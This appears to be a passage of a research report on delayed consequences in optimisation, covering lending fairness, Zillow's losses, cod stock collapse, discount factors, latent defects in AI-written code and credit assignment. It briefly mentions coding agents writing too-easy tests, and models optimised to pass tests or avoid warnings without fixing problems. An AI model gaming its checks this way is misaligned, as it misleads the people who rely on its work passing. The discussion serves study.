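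Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assume that a refusal has no effect on an applicant's score, look only at the average, and follow one round of loans because economic conditions might outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods. They also find that fairness rules cause harm less often when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because the extra lending partly corrects the bank's mistake.

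A loan that loses money on its own can be profitable once a second loan is counted. If an applicant has a 78% chance of repaying, and a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, the loan loses 0.10 on average. A bank with an optimisation horizon of one decision refuses it. But if repaying would raise the applicant's chance to 90%, a second loan would be worth 0.50. The bank can refuse a second loan after a default, so it can expect $0.78 \times 0.50 = 0.39$ from the second round. The first approval is then worth 0.29 over both rounds, and the applicant gains 25.5 points on average.

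Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, prove a more general result about lenders that bear costs only on the loans they make. If repayment improves people's later chances, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight and the disadvantaged group would both eventually have done better under a fairer policy. This holds when fairness means improving the worse-off group's position. If it means only narrowing the gap between groups, the lender can also comply by refusing more of the better-off group, so the result then requires that the lender's gain on one group outweigh its loss on the other.

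The result is less reassuring when the lender measures itself by accuracy, counting mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals. Suppose both mistakes count equally and an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender will be wrong about this person half the time. If the applicant gets a loan, defaults and drops to a 20% chance, the lender will refuse next time and be wrong only 20% of the time. Its accuracy has improved because the borrower is worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's later gains are no evidence that its borrowers have benefited. They assume the same kind of score changes as Liu and colleagues, so they don't answer the objection that nobody knows the real changes.

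Researchers use the term performative prediction for predictions that change what they predict, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) treats the delayed impact of lending as an example. A system that makes such predictions also influences its own training data. For example, a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this feedback in lending and in predicting reoffending. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, reinforcement learning methods can aim at long-term fairness directly, but they need either a known model of how people respond or some random decisions to learn from. A bank might accept a few random approvals near its threshold, but random bail decisions would be much harder to justify.

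### Zillow's losses on houses

Zillow, an American property website, bought and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. Each offer depended on a forecast of what the home would sell for months later. On 2 November 2021 the company announced that it was closing the business and cutting a quarter of its staff.

Zillow's forecasts had been too high. Zillow Group (2021) reduced the value of its unsold homes by about \$304 million because it had bought homes between July and September for more than it now expected to sell them for. It also expected to lose \$240 million to \$265 million in the following quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. By the time Zillow knew it was overpaying, it had already committed to buying more homes. RISMedia (2021) reports that about 8,200 were under contract.

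According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032. It was therefore getting actual sale prices, the best check on its forecasts, for less than a third as many homes as it was buying. The write-down was about \$31,000 for each home bought. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly \$2.8 billion, or \$400,000 each, so the typical error was perhaps 8%. An error of that size is tolerable in a rough website valuation, but Zillow had bought homes at these prices.

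Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that the pandemic had broken economists' models. Zillow also said the business needed more capital than the company wanted to commit, as quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

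Sellers' choices may have made Zillow's losses worse. Suppose that half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so that its forecasts are right on average. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, three quarters of the homes it buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average. Testing the forecasts on all homes would not reveal the overpayment. Zillow didn't say how much of its loss came from this.

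Zillow still got feedback faster than lenders or schools usually do. It could re-estimate its homes' values from newer market data without waiting for every resale, and it stopped within weeks of the quarter's end.

### How catch rates hid the decline of northern cod

The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's great fisheries. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, an international commission overestimated the stock in the 1970s and set catch limits too high. The amount of cod large enough to catch fell by 82% between 1962 and 1977. Canada later took control of the fishery, but its government had to ban commercial fishing for northern cod on 2 July 1992. *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) reports that the first estimate of job losses, 19,000 fishermen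 and plant workers, proved too low.

A common way to judge a fish stock is the catch per unit of effort, such as the weight of fish a boat catches per hour. But a stock can lose half its fish without the catch per hour falling by half, and for northern cod this measure could be badly wrong. Rose and Kulka found in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* that catch rates in the Bonavista corridor, an area off Newfoundland, depended between 1990 and 1993 on how densely the cod were packed where boats were fishing, not on how many there were overall. As the stock shrank, so did the area where cod were dense, and the fleet followed them into it.

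Suppose cod fill 20 of 100 equal squares of sea. If the stock falls by 80% and the survivors crowd together, they will still fill four squares. Boats that can find those four will catch as much per hour as before.

Research surveys, which also sample places where fishermen don't expect to find cod, gave a clearer warning. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of survey tows catching less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992. The share catching more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992 and then fell to zero. A skipper who fished only the best spots might have noticed little change until those spots were empty too.

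Catch rates did fall for inshore fishermen, who leave traps and nets in place and can't chase the fish. They reported falls of 40% with traps and 75% with gillnets between 1980 and 1991 (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000, *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*). These figures probably understate the decline, because the fishermen were also using finer nets and leaving them out longer. Further north, Rose and Kulka found that catch rates fell along with the stock. So there was evidence of the decline, but the offshore boats' catch rates were falsely reassuring.

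Researchers disagree about how much of the collapse overfishing caused, since cod were also growing more slowly in the 1980s and fewer young fish were joining the stock. Whatever the cause, an AI system rewarded for catch per hour in the Bonavista corridor would have received good rewards almost until the end of the collapse. Extending its optimisation horizon by a few years would have added more misleading rewards.

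### Clark's result on discounting

An accurate count of the fish doesn't guarantee that anyone will conserve them. In 1973 Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed that even a sole owner, with no rivals racing for the fish, can make the most money by fishing a stock to extinction if the owner discounts future income heavily enough.

Let $x$ be the weight of fish in the sea. A common model of growth is the logistic curve:

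$$F(x) = r x \left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the size the stock reaches if nobody fishes, and $r$ is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. Income a year from now is worth $e^{-\delta}$ of the same income today, where $\delta$ is the discount rate. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, give a general rule for the best stock, which reduces to $F'(x) = \delta$ if catching fish costs nothing. An extra tonne left in the sea adds $F'(x)$ tonnes of growth a year, and selling that tonne and investing the money earns $\delta$. The owner should fish until the two are equal. For logistic growth, this gives

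$$r\left(1 - \frac{2x}{K}\right) = \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{r}\right)$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the best stock is $0.375K$. If $K$ is 100,000 tonnes and the stock starts at 50,000, the owner catches 12,500 tonnes at once and then about 4,690 a year forever. The yearly catches are worth 93,750 tonnes today ($4{,}687.5/0.05$), for a total of 106,250. Keeping the stock at 50,000 and catching 5,000 a year would be worth 100,000, and catching every fish immediately would be worth 50,000.

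If $\delta$ is 0.25, no stock is worth keeping. A stock grows by at most 20% a year, and by a smaller percentage the larger it is, while money earns 25%. A permanent catch of 5,000 tonnes a year is worth only 20,000 tonnes today, so the owner does best to take all 50,000 at once. The same is true for any $\delta$ above $r$.

### The same result as a training discount factor

A learning system's discount factor $\gamma$ serves the same purpose as $\delta$. If the system decides every $\tau$ years, discounting by $\gamma$ at each decision corresponds to a yearly rate of $\delta = -\ln\gamma/\tau$. (*Fishery Economics* compounds interest yearly, so its factor for a year is $1/(1+\delta)$, which is nearly the same at low rates.) For a system that decides once a year, a $\delta$ of 0.05 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.951. At $r = 0.2$, extinction becomes optimal when the yearly $\gamma$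 drops below about 0.82.

Many developers would regard $\gamma = 0.99$ as far-sighted, but in this fishery it can lead to extinction:

| Time between decisions | Yearly discount rate at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Best stock as a share of $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.010 | 47% |
| One month | 0.12 | 20% |
| One week | 0.52 | 0 |
| One day | 3.7 | 0 |

A system that set the catch daily would need a $\gamma$ above about 0.99945 to leave any fish. If an engineer switched from yearly to daily decisions without adjusting $\gamma$, a system that had been conserving fish could start catching all of them, even though the reward function had not changed.

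Setting $\gamma$ to 1 doesn't solve the problem if the episode ends. With costless fishing and a ten-year episode, the best undiscounted policy keeps the stock at $K/2$ to maximise the yearly catch, then takes every remaining fish on the last day, because fish left in the sea earn no reward. The designer would have to add a reward for the stock that remains, which means estimating what those fish will be worth in years that training doesn't cover.

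### When extinction stops being optimal

Clark's extinction result depends on the assumption that fishing costs nothing, but fish become harder to find as they become scarce. Suppose the cost of catching a tonne rises as the stock falls, and equals the selling price when the stock is down to 10% of $K$. Even at $r = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.25$, the rule of Clark and colleagues then gives a best stock of about 22% of $K$ instead of zero. Sinn (1982) similarly argues that with realistic costs, even a species that grows very slowly should not be fished to extinction. The cod are a reason for caution, since crowding can keep fish easy to catch when few are left.

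Fishing costs can also make a larger stock more profitable than a smaller one. A study of two tuna stocks, a prawn fishery and orange roughy concluded that conservation could bring both more fish and higher profits (described in University of Washington, 2007).

However, a low discount rate isn't always enough to save a species. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) considers species that die out once their numbers fall below some minimum. If the stock is only slightly above that minimum, recovery takes so long that catching the last fish can be more profitable than letting the stock recover, whatever the discount rate. For species without such a minimum, she finds that a discount rate above the growth rate leads to extinction if the starting stock is small, but not necessarily if it is large. Earlier overfishing can therefore make extinction profitable for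 an owner who would otherwise have kept the stock.

If the owner of a depleted stock can resell unused boats at full price, Clark and colleagues find that the best policy is to stop fishing completely until the stock reaches its target. At $r = 0.2$, a stock at 5% of $K$ would take about 12 years to grow to 37.5%. If nobody will buy the boats, the owner may fish the stock below its long-run target until they wear out, because their purchase price is already spent and using them costs less than buying new ones would. Building too many boats can therefore affect the fish for years afterwards.

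### A reinforcement learning agent as fishery manager

*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) reports on reinforcement learning agents that managed a simulated fishery. A harvest control rule uses measurements of the fish stock, often just its total weight, to set how much to catch. In one test, the agents earned reward for catching trophy-sized fish and could also observe the average weight of the fish.

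The agents learned on their own to wait after a surge in young fish until that generation had grown to a valuable size. On average, they fished it heavily between 8 and 15 time steps after the surge. The policy produced more total value but a less steady income, which would matter to crews who need to work every year.

The experiment is evidence that a learning system can give up early catches for better later ones when its simulator models the later catches and its reward counts them. It doesn't show how such a policy would perform in a real sea, where the measurements may be wrong. If the simulator's designers had assumed that catch rates always track the size of the stock, an agent trained in it could have kept fishing northern cod because catches from the last few crowded patches were still good.

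## Defects in AI-written code that surface after acceptance

Testing software takes much less time than finding out how a loan or a fishing quota turns out. A computer can run a new program within seconds and test thousands an hour, which makes coding well suited to reinforcement learning. But a test checks only the cases its author thought of, and people may use and change the program for years.

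### What a passing test leaves out

In a typical coding task, an AI agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature, edits the files and submits its work. It earns its reward if its changes pass a set of automated tests, and the episode ends there. Most public benchmarks for coding agents work the same way. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) object in *SlopCodeBench* that these benchmarks check a solution once against a complete specification, which doesn't measure how easily anyone can extend the code when the requirements change. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the code is readable or secure.

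AI companies may reward other qualities too, but they publish little about the exact mix. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* that training models to pass tests may be one reason the models write needlessly complicated code, but their study did not test this explanation.

Suppose an online shop sells in France and Germany, and an agent writes this function to add sales tax:

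```python
def price_with_tax(price, country):
    if country == "FR":
        return price * 1.20
    if country == "DE":
        return price * 1.19
    return price
```

Suppose an AI writes a function that adds tax to a shop's prices. The tests check one French price and one German price, and both pass. When the shop starts selling in Spain, the function adds no tax and gives no error message, so the shop undercharges every Spanish customer until its accountant notices. This is a latent defect, a fault that is present when the work is accepted but noticed only later.

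The function also carries technical debt, which is a shortcut that saves time now and makes later changes harder. The agent put the tax rates directly into the code. If it also copied them into the invoicing and refund code, a developer who updates a rate has to find all three copies, and missing one creates a new defect. A more careful test, such as one with an unknown country, would have caught the missing Spanish tax. No test of the function's output would catch the copied rates, because the output is correct until a rate changes. (An agent that writes its own tests can also make them too easy, a separate problem that Farquhar and colleagues studied.)

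### Following AI-written commits on GitHub

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for both kinds of fault in public projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. A project's repository holds its code and a history of commits, or saved sets of changes. Many AI tools leave a trace in the commits they write, such as a bot's account name or a line crediting the assistant as co-author. The team searched for these traces in repositories that at least 100 users had starred. The 302,579 commits they analysed came from 6,299 repositories and were written wholly or partly by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin.

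For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis tools on the changed files as they were before and after it. These tools look for suspicious patterns without running the program. The researchers attributed a new warning to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed. They did not count a warning as new if it had only moved to a different line. They then checked whether each issue was still in the latest version of the repository by matching the type of warning and the surrounding code.

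The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to understand or change without necessarily breaking it. The most common was an error handler that catches every kind of error, which can hide a failure. Correctness issues, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, made up 6.0%, and security issues made up 4.7%.

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue. The 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, an average of 17.5 each. Most were undefined names, and one missing definition can trigger a warning at every use of the name, so there were probably far fewer separate mistakes than issues.

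AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and also more correctness issues than they fixed. The counting rule favours the AI tools, because a new warning counts against a commit only if it is on a changed line, while any old warning that disappears counts as fixed, even if the commit just replaced the code around it. The near-balance in code smells is therefore weak evidence that the assistants fix as many problems as they introduce.

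### How long the issues lasted

The team could track 464,900 of the issues, and 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share hardly depended on age:

| Time since the issue appeared | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

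If developers kept removing issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. The flat pattern suggests that most issues disappear within weeks and that developers mostly leave the others alone. However, the four groups come from different mixes of projects and tools, and an issue also counts as gone if someone deleted the whole file.

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. All 99 commits they could verify came from the named assistant. Of 99 issues, 14 were false alarms, and in 15 cases the method was wrong about whether the issue had survived. The reported error rates imply that it missed 9 of the 48 issues that had survived and wrongly counted 6 of the other 51 as surviving. If the same rates held across the whole dataset, the true survival rate would be about 16% instead of 22.7%. But nearly half of the sampled issues had survived, compared with less than a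 quarter overall, so the sample may not be typical. The 22.7% figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

The study also doesn't compare AI-written code with human-written code. Liu and colleagues explain that they couldn't assemble a reliable set of purely human commits because many developers use AI without leaving a trace. Earlier research they cite found that code smells can last a long time in human-written code too. Their results show that faults in AI-written code can persist, but not that they persist longer than those in human-written code.

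### Individual bugs and when they came to light

Some of the faults broke software that people were using. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, a commit by Devin passed an undefined variable, `cache`, so the function crashed when it reached that line. The maintainers fixed it 42 days later. In Intel's librealsense, software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a performance-testing script with a named constant that it never defined. A maintainer fixed it after about three weeks.

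Security faults also lasted. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot put a user-supplied table name straight into a database query, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The fault remained for several weeks. In December 2024, a Devin commit to another project added a web request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever. That fault was still there when the study ended.

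Liu and colleagues don't report how many users these faults affected. To trace an outage to AI-written code, researchers would also need the company's internal incident records, which outsiders usually can't see.

All four faults were detectable on the day the agent wrote them, because standard checking tools look for these patterns. An AI developer could run such tools before assigning the reward, so the evaluation horizon could stay short for this kind of fault. The warnings would then be a surrogate for later trouble, with the usual risk that an agent learns to avoid the warning without fixing the problem. Copied tax rates and badly organised code are harder to evaluate early, because the harm depends on changes that nobody has asked for yet.

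### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues did have a comparison group. They matched 806 GitHub projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, and compared how each group changed over time. They dated each adoption by the project's first Cursor configuration file. For example, if warnings rose by 50% in the adopting projects and 20% in the others, the estimated effect would be a 25% increase ($1.5/1.2 = 1.25$).

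In the first month, Cursor adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period, static analysis warnings were 30% higher and code complexity was 42% higher, and both increases lasted. An evaluation after four weeks would have shown the large gain in output but little of the increase in warnings and complexity.

Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for the size of each project, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. Their models suggest that complexity slows later work, though it would have to increase about threefold to cancel the speed gain. They think many developers also got frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

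The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors. Developers in the comparison group could have been using other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, when many people already had some AI help.

### Files that needed fewer repairs

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, followed 508 files written by AI agents and 508 written by people in the same 100 repositories, each for at least six months. Contrary to what the results above might suggest, people changed the agents' files about half as often as the human-written ones in the first month. The gap narrowed from the fourth month.

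The agents' files also needed fewer bug fixes, 181 compared with 284. The most common change to the agents' files was adding a new feature, which the team takes as a sign that the original code often lacked something people wanted. Human accounts made 83% of the later changes to these files, though some of those developers may have been using AI under their own names.

Few repairs can mean that the code is good, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand. Some files may also be unused, so their bugs would go unnoticed. The team didn't match files by purpose, so agents may have written more of the simple ones. The results are evidence against a wave of urgent repairs in the first six months, but they don't establish how good the code is.

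*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 studies and also finds both improvements and risks. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that may provide a direct comparison. The researchers will take problems that people fixed before 2021, return each project to its state before the fix, and have agents solve the same problem. They will then compare the two solutions and estimate whether technical debt would build up faster over many releases. One difficulty is that the projects are public, so the training data for the agents' models may include the human fixes.

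### Asking someone else to change the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured technical debt more directly than warnings and repair counts do, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

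In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. In the second phase, the people who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality. Any difference was at most small and highly uncertain. This is good evidence that AI help doesn't automatically make the next developer's work harder, because the researchers assigned the code at random and measured the work it caused.

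The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so the participants wrote much of the code themselves with the assistant's help. The lead author works at CodeScene, which makes the code-quality score used in the study, but the completion times don't depend on that score. Each solution also went through only one later change, and technical debt may take several rounds of changes to show.

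### Agents that build on their own earlier work

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, with 196 stages in total. An agent writes a program for the first stage, then extends its own code at each later one, without seeing the final tests or knowing what will come next. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python files, then has to support JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. If it wrote the first version around Python alone, it has to redo much of the work.

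None of the 15 models tested completed any problem without a mistake. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Tests from earlier stages still count, so one early error can cause a model to fail every later stage. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for each new stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages.

They also measured how the structure of the code changed. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function, and each function gets a weight:

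$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a total mass of 200, and so does the large one, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, raising it to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 64%. If the agent instead writes three more small functions of the same size, erosion falls to 43%, although both versions could pass the same tests.

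Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or wasteful, rose during 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it got worse faster. Telling agents to write clean code improved their first version, but the code then deteriorated as quickly as it did without that instruction.

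The verbosity comparison is partly unfair to the agents, because the researchers based some of their rules for wasteful code on patterns they had seen in AI output. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem, but an agent trained to reduce erosion could split one function of complexity 20 into two of complexity 10 and score zero without making the program clearer. The agents also worked without a human reviewer, and results for newer models may differ. Still, the benchmark comes closer than ordinary coding tests to measuring delayed consequences, because an agent that takes a shortcut at the first stage must still work with the resulting code at the fifth.

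### A company that doubled its output

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the company's code) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

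The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A stable merge rate is not very reassuring, because the company had changed who decided what to merge.

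This company may be an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few heavy AI users may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.

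The follow-up period after each merge was too short to rule out latent defects. The check for later fixes covered at most 14 days, but the Firecrawl bug took 42 days to fix and the librealsense bug about 21. The check also counted only fixes by the same author, although a colleague may find the problem. The steepest rise in AI-written pull requests came after November 2025, and much of the AI-written code was therefore less than six months old when the study ended.

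Fast growth can also hide late faults. The company's monthly pull requests grew 3.1-fold, or roughly 9% a month. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault that leads someone to revert them six months later. Volume grows by about two thirds in that time, so those reverts make up only 3% of the current month's pull requests. If the rate of faulty changes rose to 8%, reverts would still be less than 5% of the total. This distortion is small if developers make most reverts within days, but then a flat revert rate is weak evidence about faults that take months to appear.

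He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out longer-term harm because their measures don't capture incidents or maintainability. They also estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. They had no records linking each fix to the code that caused the bug, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs faster or fixing new ones in AI-written code.

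## Attributing a late outcome to one earlier action

The software company that doubled its output had no records linking each bug fix to the code that caused the bug. Online advertisers usually have such a link, because a shop can record which advert a buyer clicked. But the purchase may come weeks after the click, and advertisers want to learn from the click right away.

### Training on purchases that haven't happened yet

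Many advertisers pay only when a click leads to a purchase, so an advertising system has to predict how likely a purchase is. A purchase can happen up to a month after someone sees the advert, according to Chapelle (2014), *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*. Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* gives a limit of 90 days after a click, and says that recent results may look weaker than older ones because of this delay.

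The simplest approach is to count everyone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer, but some of them will buy later, so the system learns purchase rates that are too low. Chapelle's model allows for two kinds of people without a purchase: those who will never buy, and those who will buy later. If $p$ is the chance that someone eventually buys, and buyers' delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1/\lambda$ days, the chance of seeing no purchase after $e$ days is

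$$1 - p + p\exp(-\lambda e)$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% and the mean delay is 10 days, so $\lambda = 0.1$. After five days, the probability of having seen no purchase is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.607 = 0.961$, so a system that treats "not yet" as "no" would learn a purchase rate of 3.9%.

| Days since the click | Share who have bought | Chance that someone who hasn't bought still will |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
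| 5 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.6% |

With this formula, training can treat the lack of a purchase after 30 days as an almost certain "no", and the lack of one after one day as almost no evidence. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, note that Chapelle's model is slow to fit and propose correcting the simple estimate afterwards. In the example, 39% of buyers have bought by day five, so dividing the observed 3.9% by 39% gives the true 10%.

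The simple approach also makes unfair comparisons. An advert with month-old clicks would appear to sell more than twice as well as an identical one with five-day-old clicks. For harms, the error makes newer systems look safer. If 10% of users eventually come to harm after a mean delay of a year, the observed harm rate will be 0.8% for an AI model released a month ago and 6.3% for an equally harmful one released a year ago.

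The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the assumed delays. We would also see a purchase rate of 3.9% after five days if only 5% of people ever bought, with a mean delay of 3.2 days. The two cases differ in how fast purchases tail off during those five days, but the model can use this difference only if real delays are roughly exponential. The Google paper *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, include some very long ones, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time.

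Safari and colleagues also assume that almost no purchases come after a fixed window, which was 30 days in their data from the advertising company Criteo. Advertisers can choose a sensible window from past sales, but nobody has comparable data for the effects of a new kind of AI advice. If a harm first appears in the fifth year, the first month's data contain no examples of it for a model to fit.

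Waiting for complete data can also make a model worse. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes how Twitter predicted clicks on video adverts, which can come a day after the advert appears. Twitter had found that updating its model even five minutes late could badly hurt performance, so it trained on every advert immediately as "not clicked" and added a second, positive example if a click arrived. If 10 of 100 people eventually click, the training data contains 110 examples, 10 of them positive, which gives a click rate of 9.1%. Dividing the positive examples by the negative ones gives the true rate of 10%. In live tests, methods that corrected for the late clicks earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than training without a correction.

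### Credit within a long episode

An advert click is a single action, but one result in a long episode may depend on hundreds of actions. In 1961, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky asked how to divide the credit among them. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) quotes his question as one that is still a problem in training language-model agents.

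The most direct method, called a Monte Carlo return, is to try an action many times and average the total reward that follows. With enough tries, the average is right, but each total also includes the effects of everything that happened later. Suppose one first action adds 1 more to the total than another, and each later step adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. With four later steps, about 32 tries of each first action are enough to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5. With 100 later steps, it takes 800 tries of each.

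Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids much of this noise by not waiting for the end. It keeps an estimate $V$ of how much reward will follow each state, and after each step it moves the estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The drawback is that the effect of a late reward moves back only one state per episode. Suppose every episode passes through the same states and ends with a reward of 1, all estimates start at zero, and each estimate is the average of its targets so far. The last state's estimate is correct after one episode. The state before it first averages in a zero, because the last state's estimate was still zero then, and the state before that averages in several wrong values. The tenth state from the end needs roughly 9,000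 episodes for its estimate to get halfway to the correct value, and the twentieth needs roughly 200 million.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD needs to correct its errors can grow exponentially with the delay. In the example, a fixed learning rate of 0.1 would be much faster, bringing the tenth state's estimate halfway to its correct value in about 100 episodes, but the estimates would keep fluctuating if rewards were random.

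### Moving the reward back to the action that earned it

RUDDER gives the delayed reward earlier. A neural network reads each finished episode and learns to predict the final score at every step. Each action then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. Suppose the network predicts 50, 50, 90 and 90 after four successive actions, and the final score is 100. The third action receives 40, the second and fourth receive nothing, and the remaining 10 comes as a correction at the end. The first action receives 50, but this does no harm because the algorithm compares it only with what other first actions receive.

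The rewards still add up to 100. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this kind of redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the network's predictions are poor. Better predictions make learning faster.

In one test of RUDDER, an agent on a grid could walk to a time bomb and try to defuse it, which earned 1,000 points at the end of the episode half of the time. It could instead run away at once and collect small rewards for each step. RUDDER learned faster than TD, Monte Carlo and a search method to try defusing the bomb at every delay tested, and its lead grew with the delay.

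The results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. RUDDER had a higher final score than the method it was built on in 29 games and a lower one in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The team reports large gains on four games that it chose for their long delays. It also warns that redistribution can create spurious rewards and that its network has trouble with very long sequences.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) takes how often the agent chose an action in episodes that led to a given outcome and divides it by how often the agent chooses that action in general. Suppose an agent takes action A in 20% of all episodes but in 60% of successful ones. The ratio is 3, so by Bayes' rule A makes success three times as likely as usual. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time overall, it succeeds 30% of the time after A. A ratio of 1 means that the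 action made no difference, so it receives no credit for the outcome.

Many older methods give more credit to more recent actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a small task that shows how this can fail. The first choice decides whether the episode ends well or badly, and the steps in between look identical and add random rewards. Temporal-difference (TD) methods could not learn the task when they relied on estimates from those steps. Monte Carlo returns worked but got worse as the noise increased. The version of their hindsight method that uses later states held up best. The version that uses the total score did no better than the standard method because it had to learn the noise as well.

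These tasks had only a handful of states, and the team left larger problems to future work. The ratio also cannot show a treatment's effect if the assistant always recommends it, no matter how much data there is. The recommendation then comes before every outcome, good or bad, so the ratio is 1 whether the treatment cures people or kills them.

### Finding the turn where a language-model agent went wrong

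Language-model agents often complete a task in dozens of steps, such as searching a website, opening pages and filling in forms. GRPO, a common training method, usually runs several attempts at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt's result compares with the others. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how this reinforces useless steps in successful attempts and discourages useful steps in failed ones.

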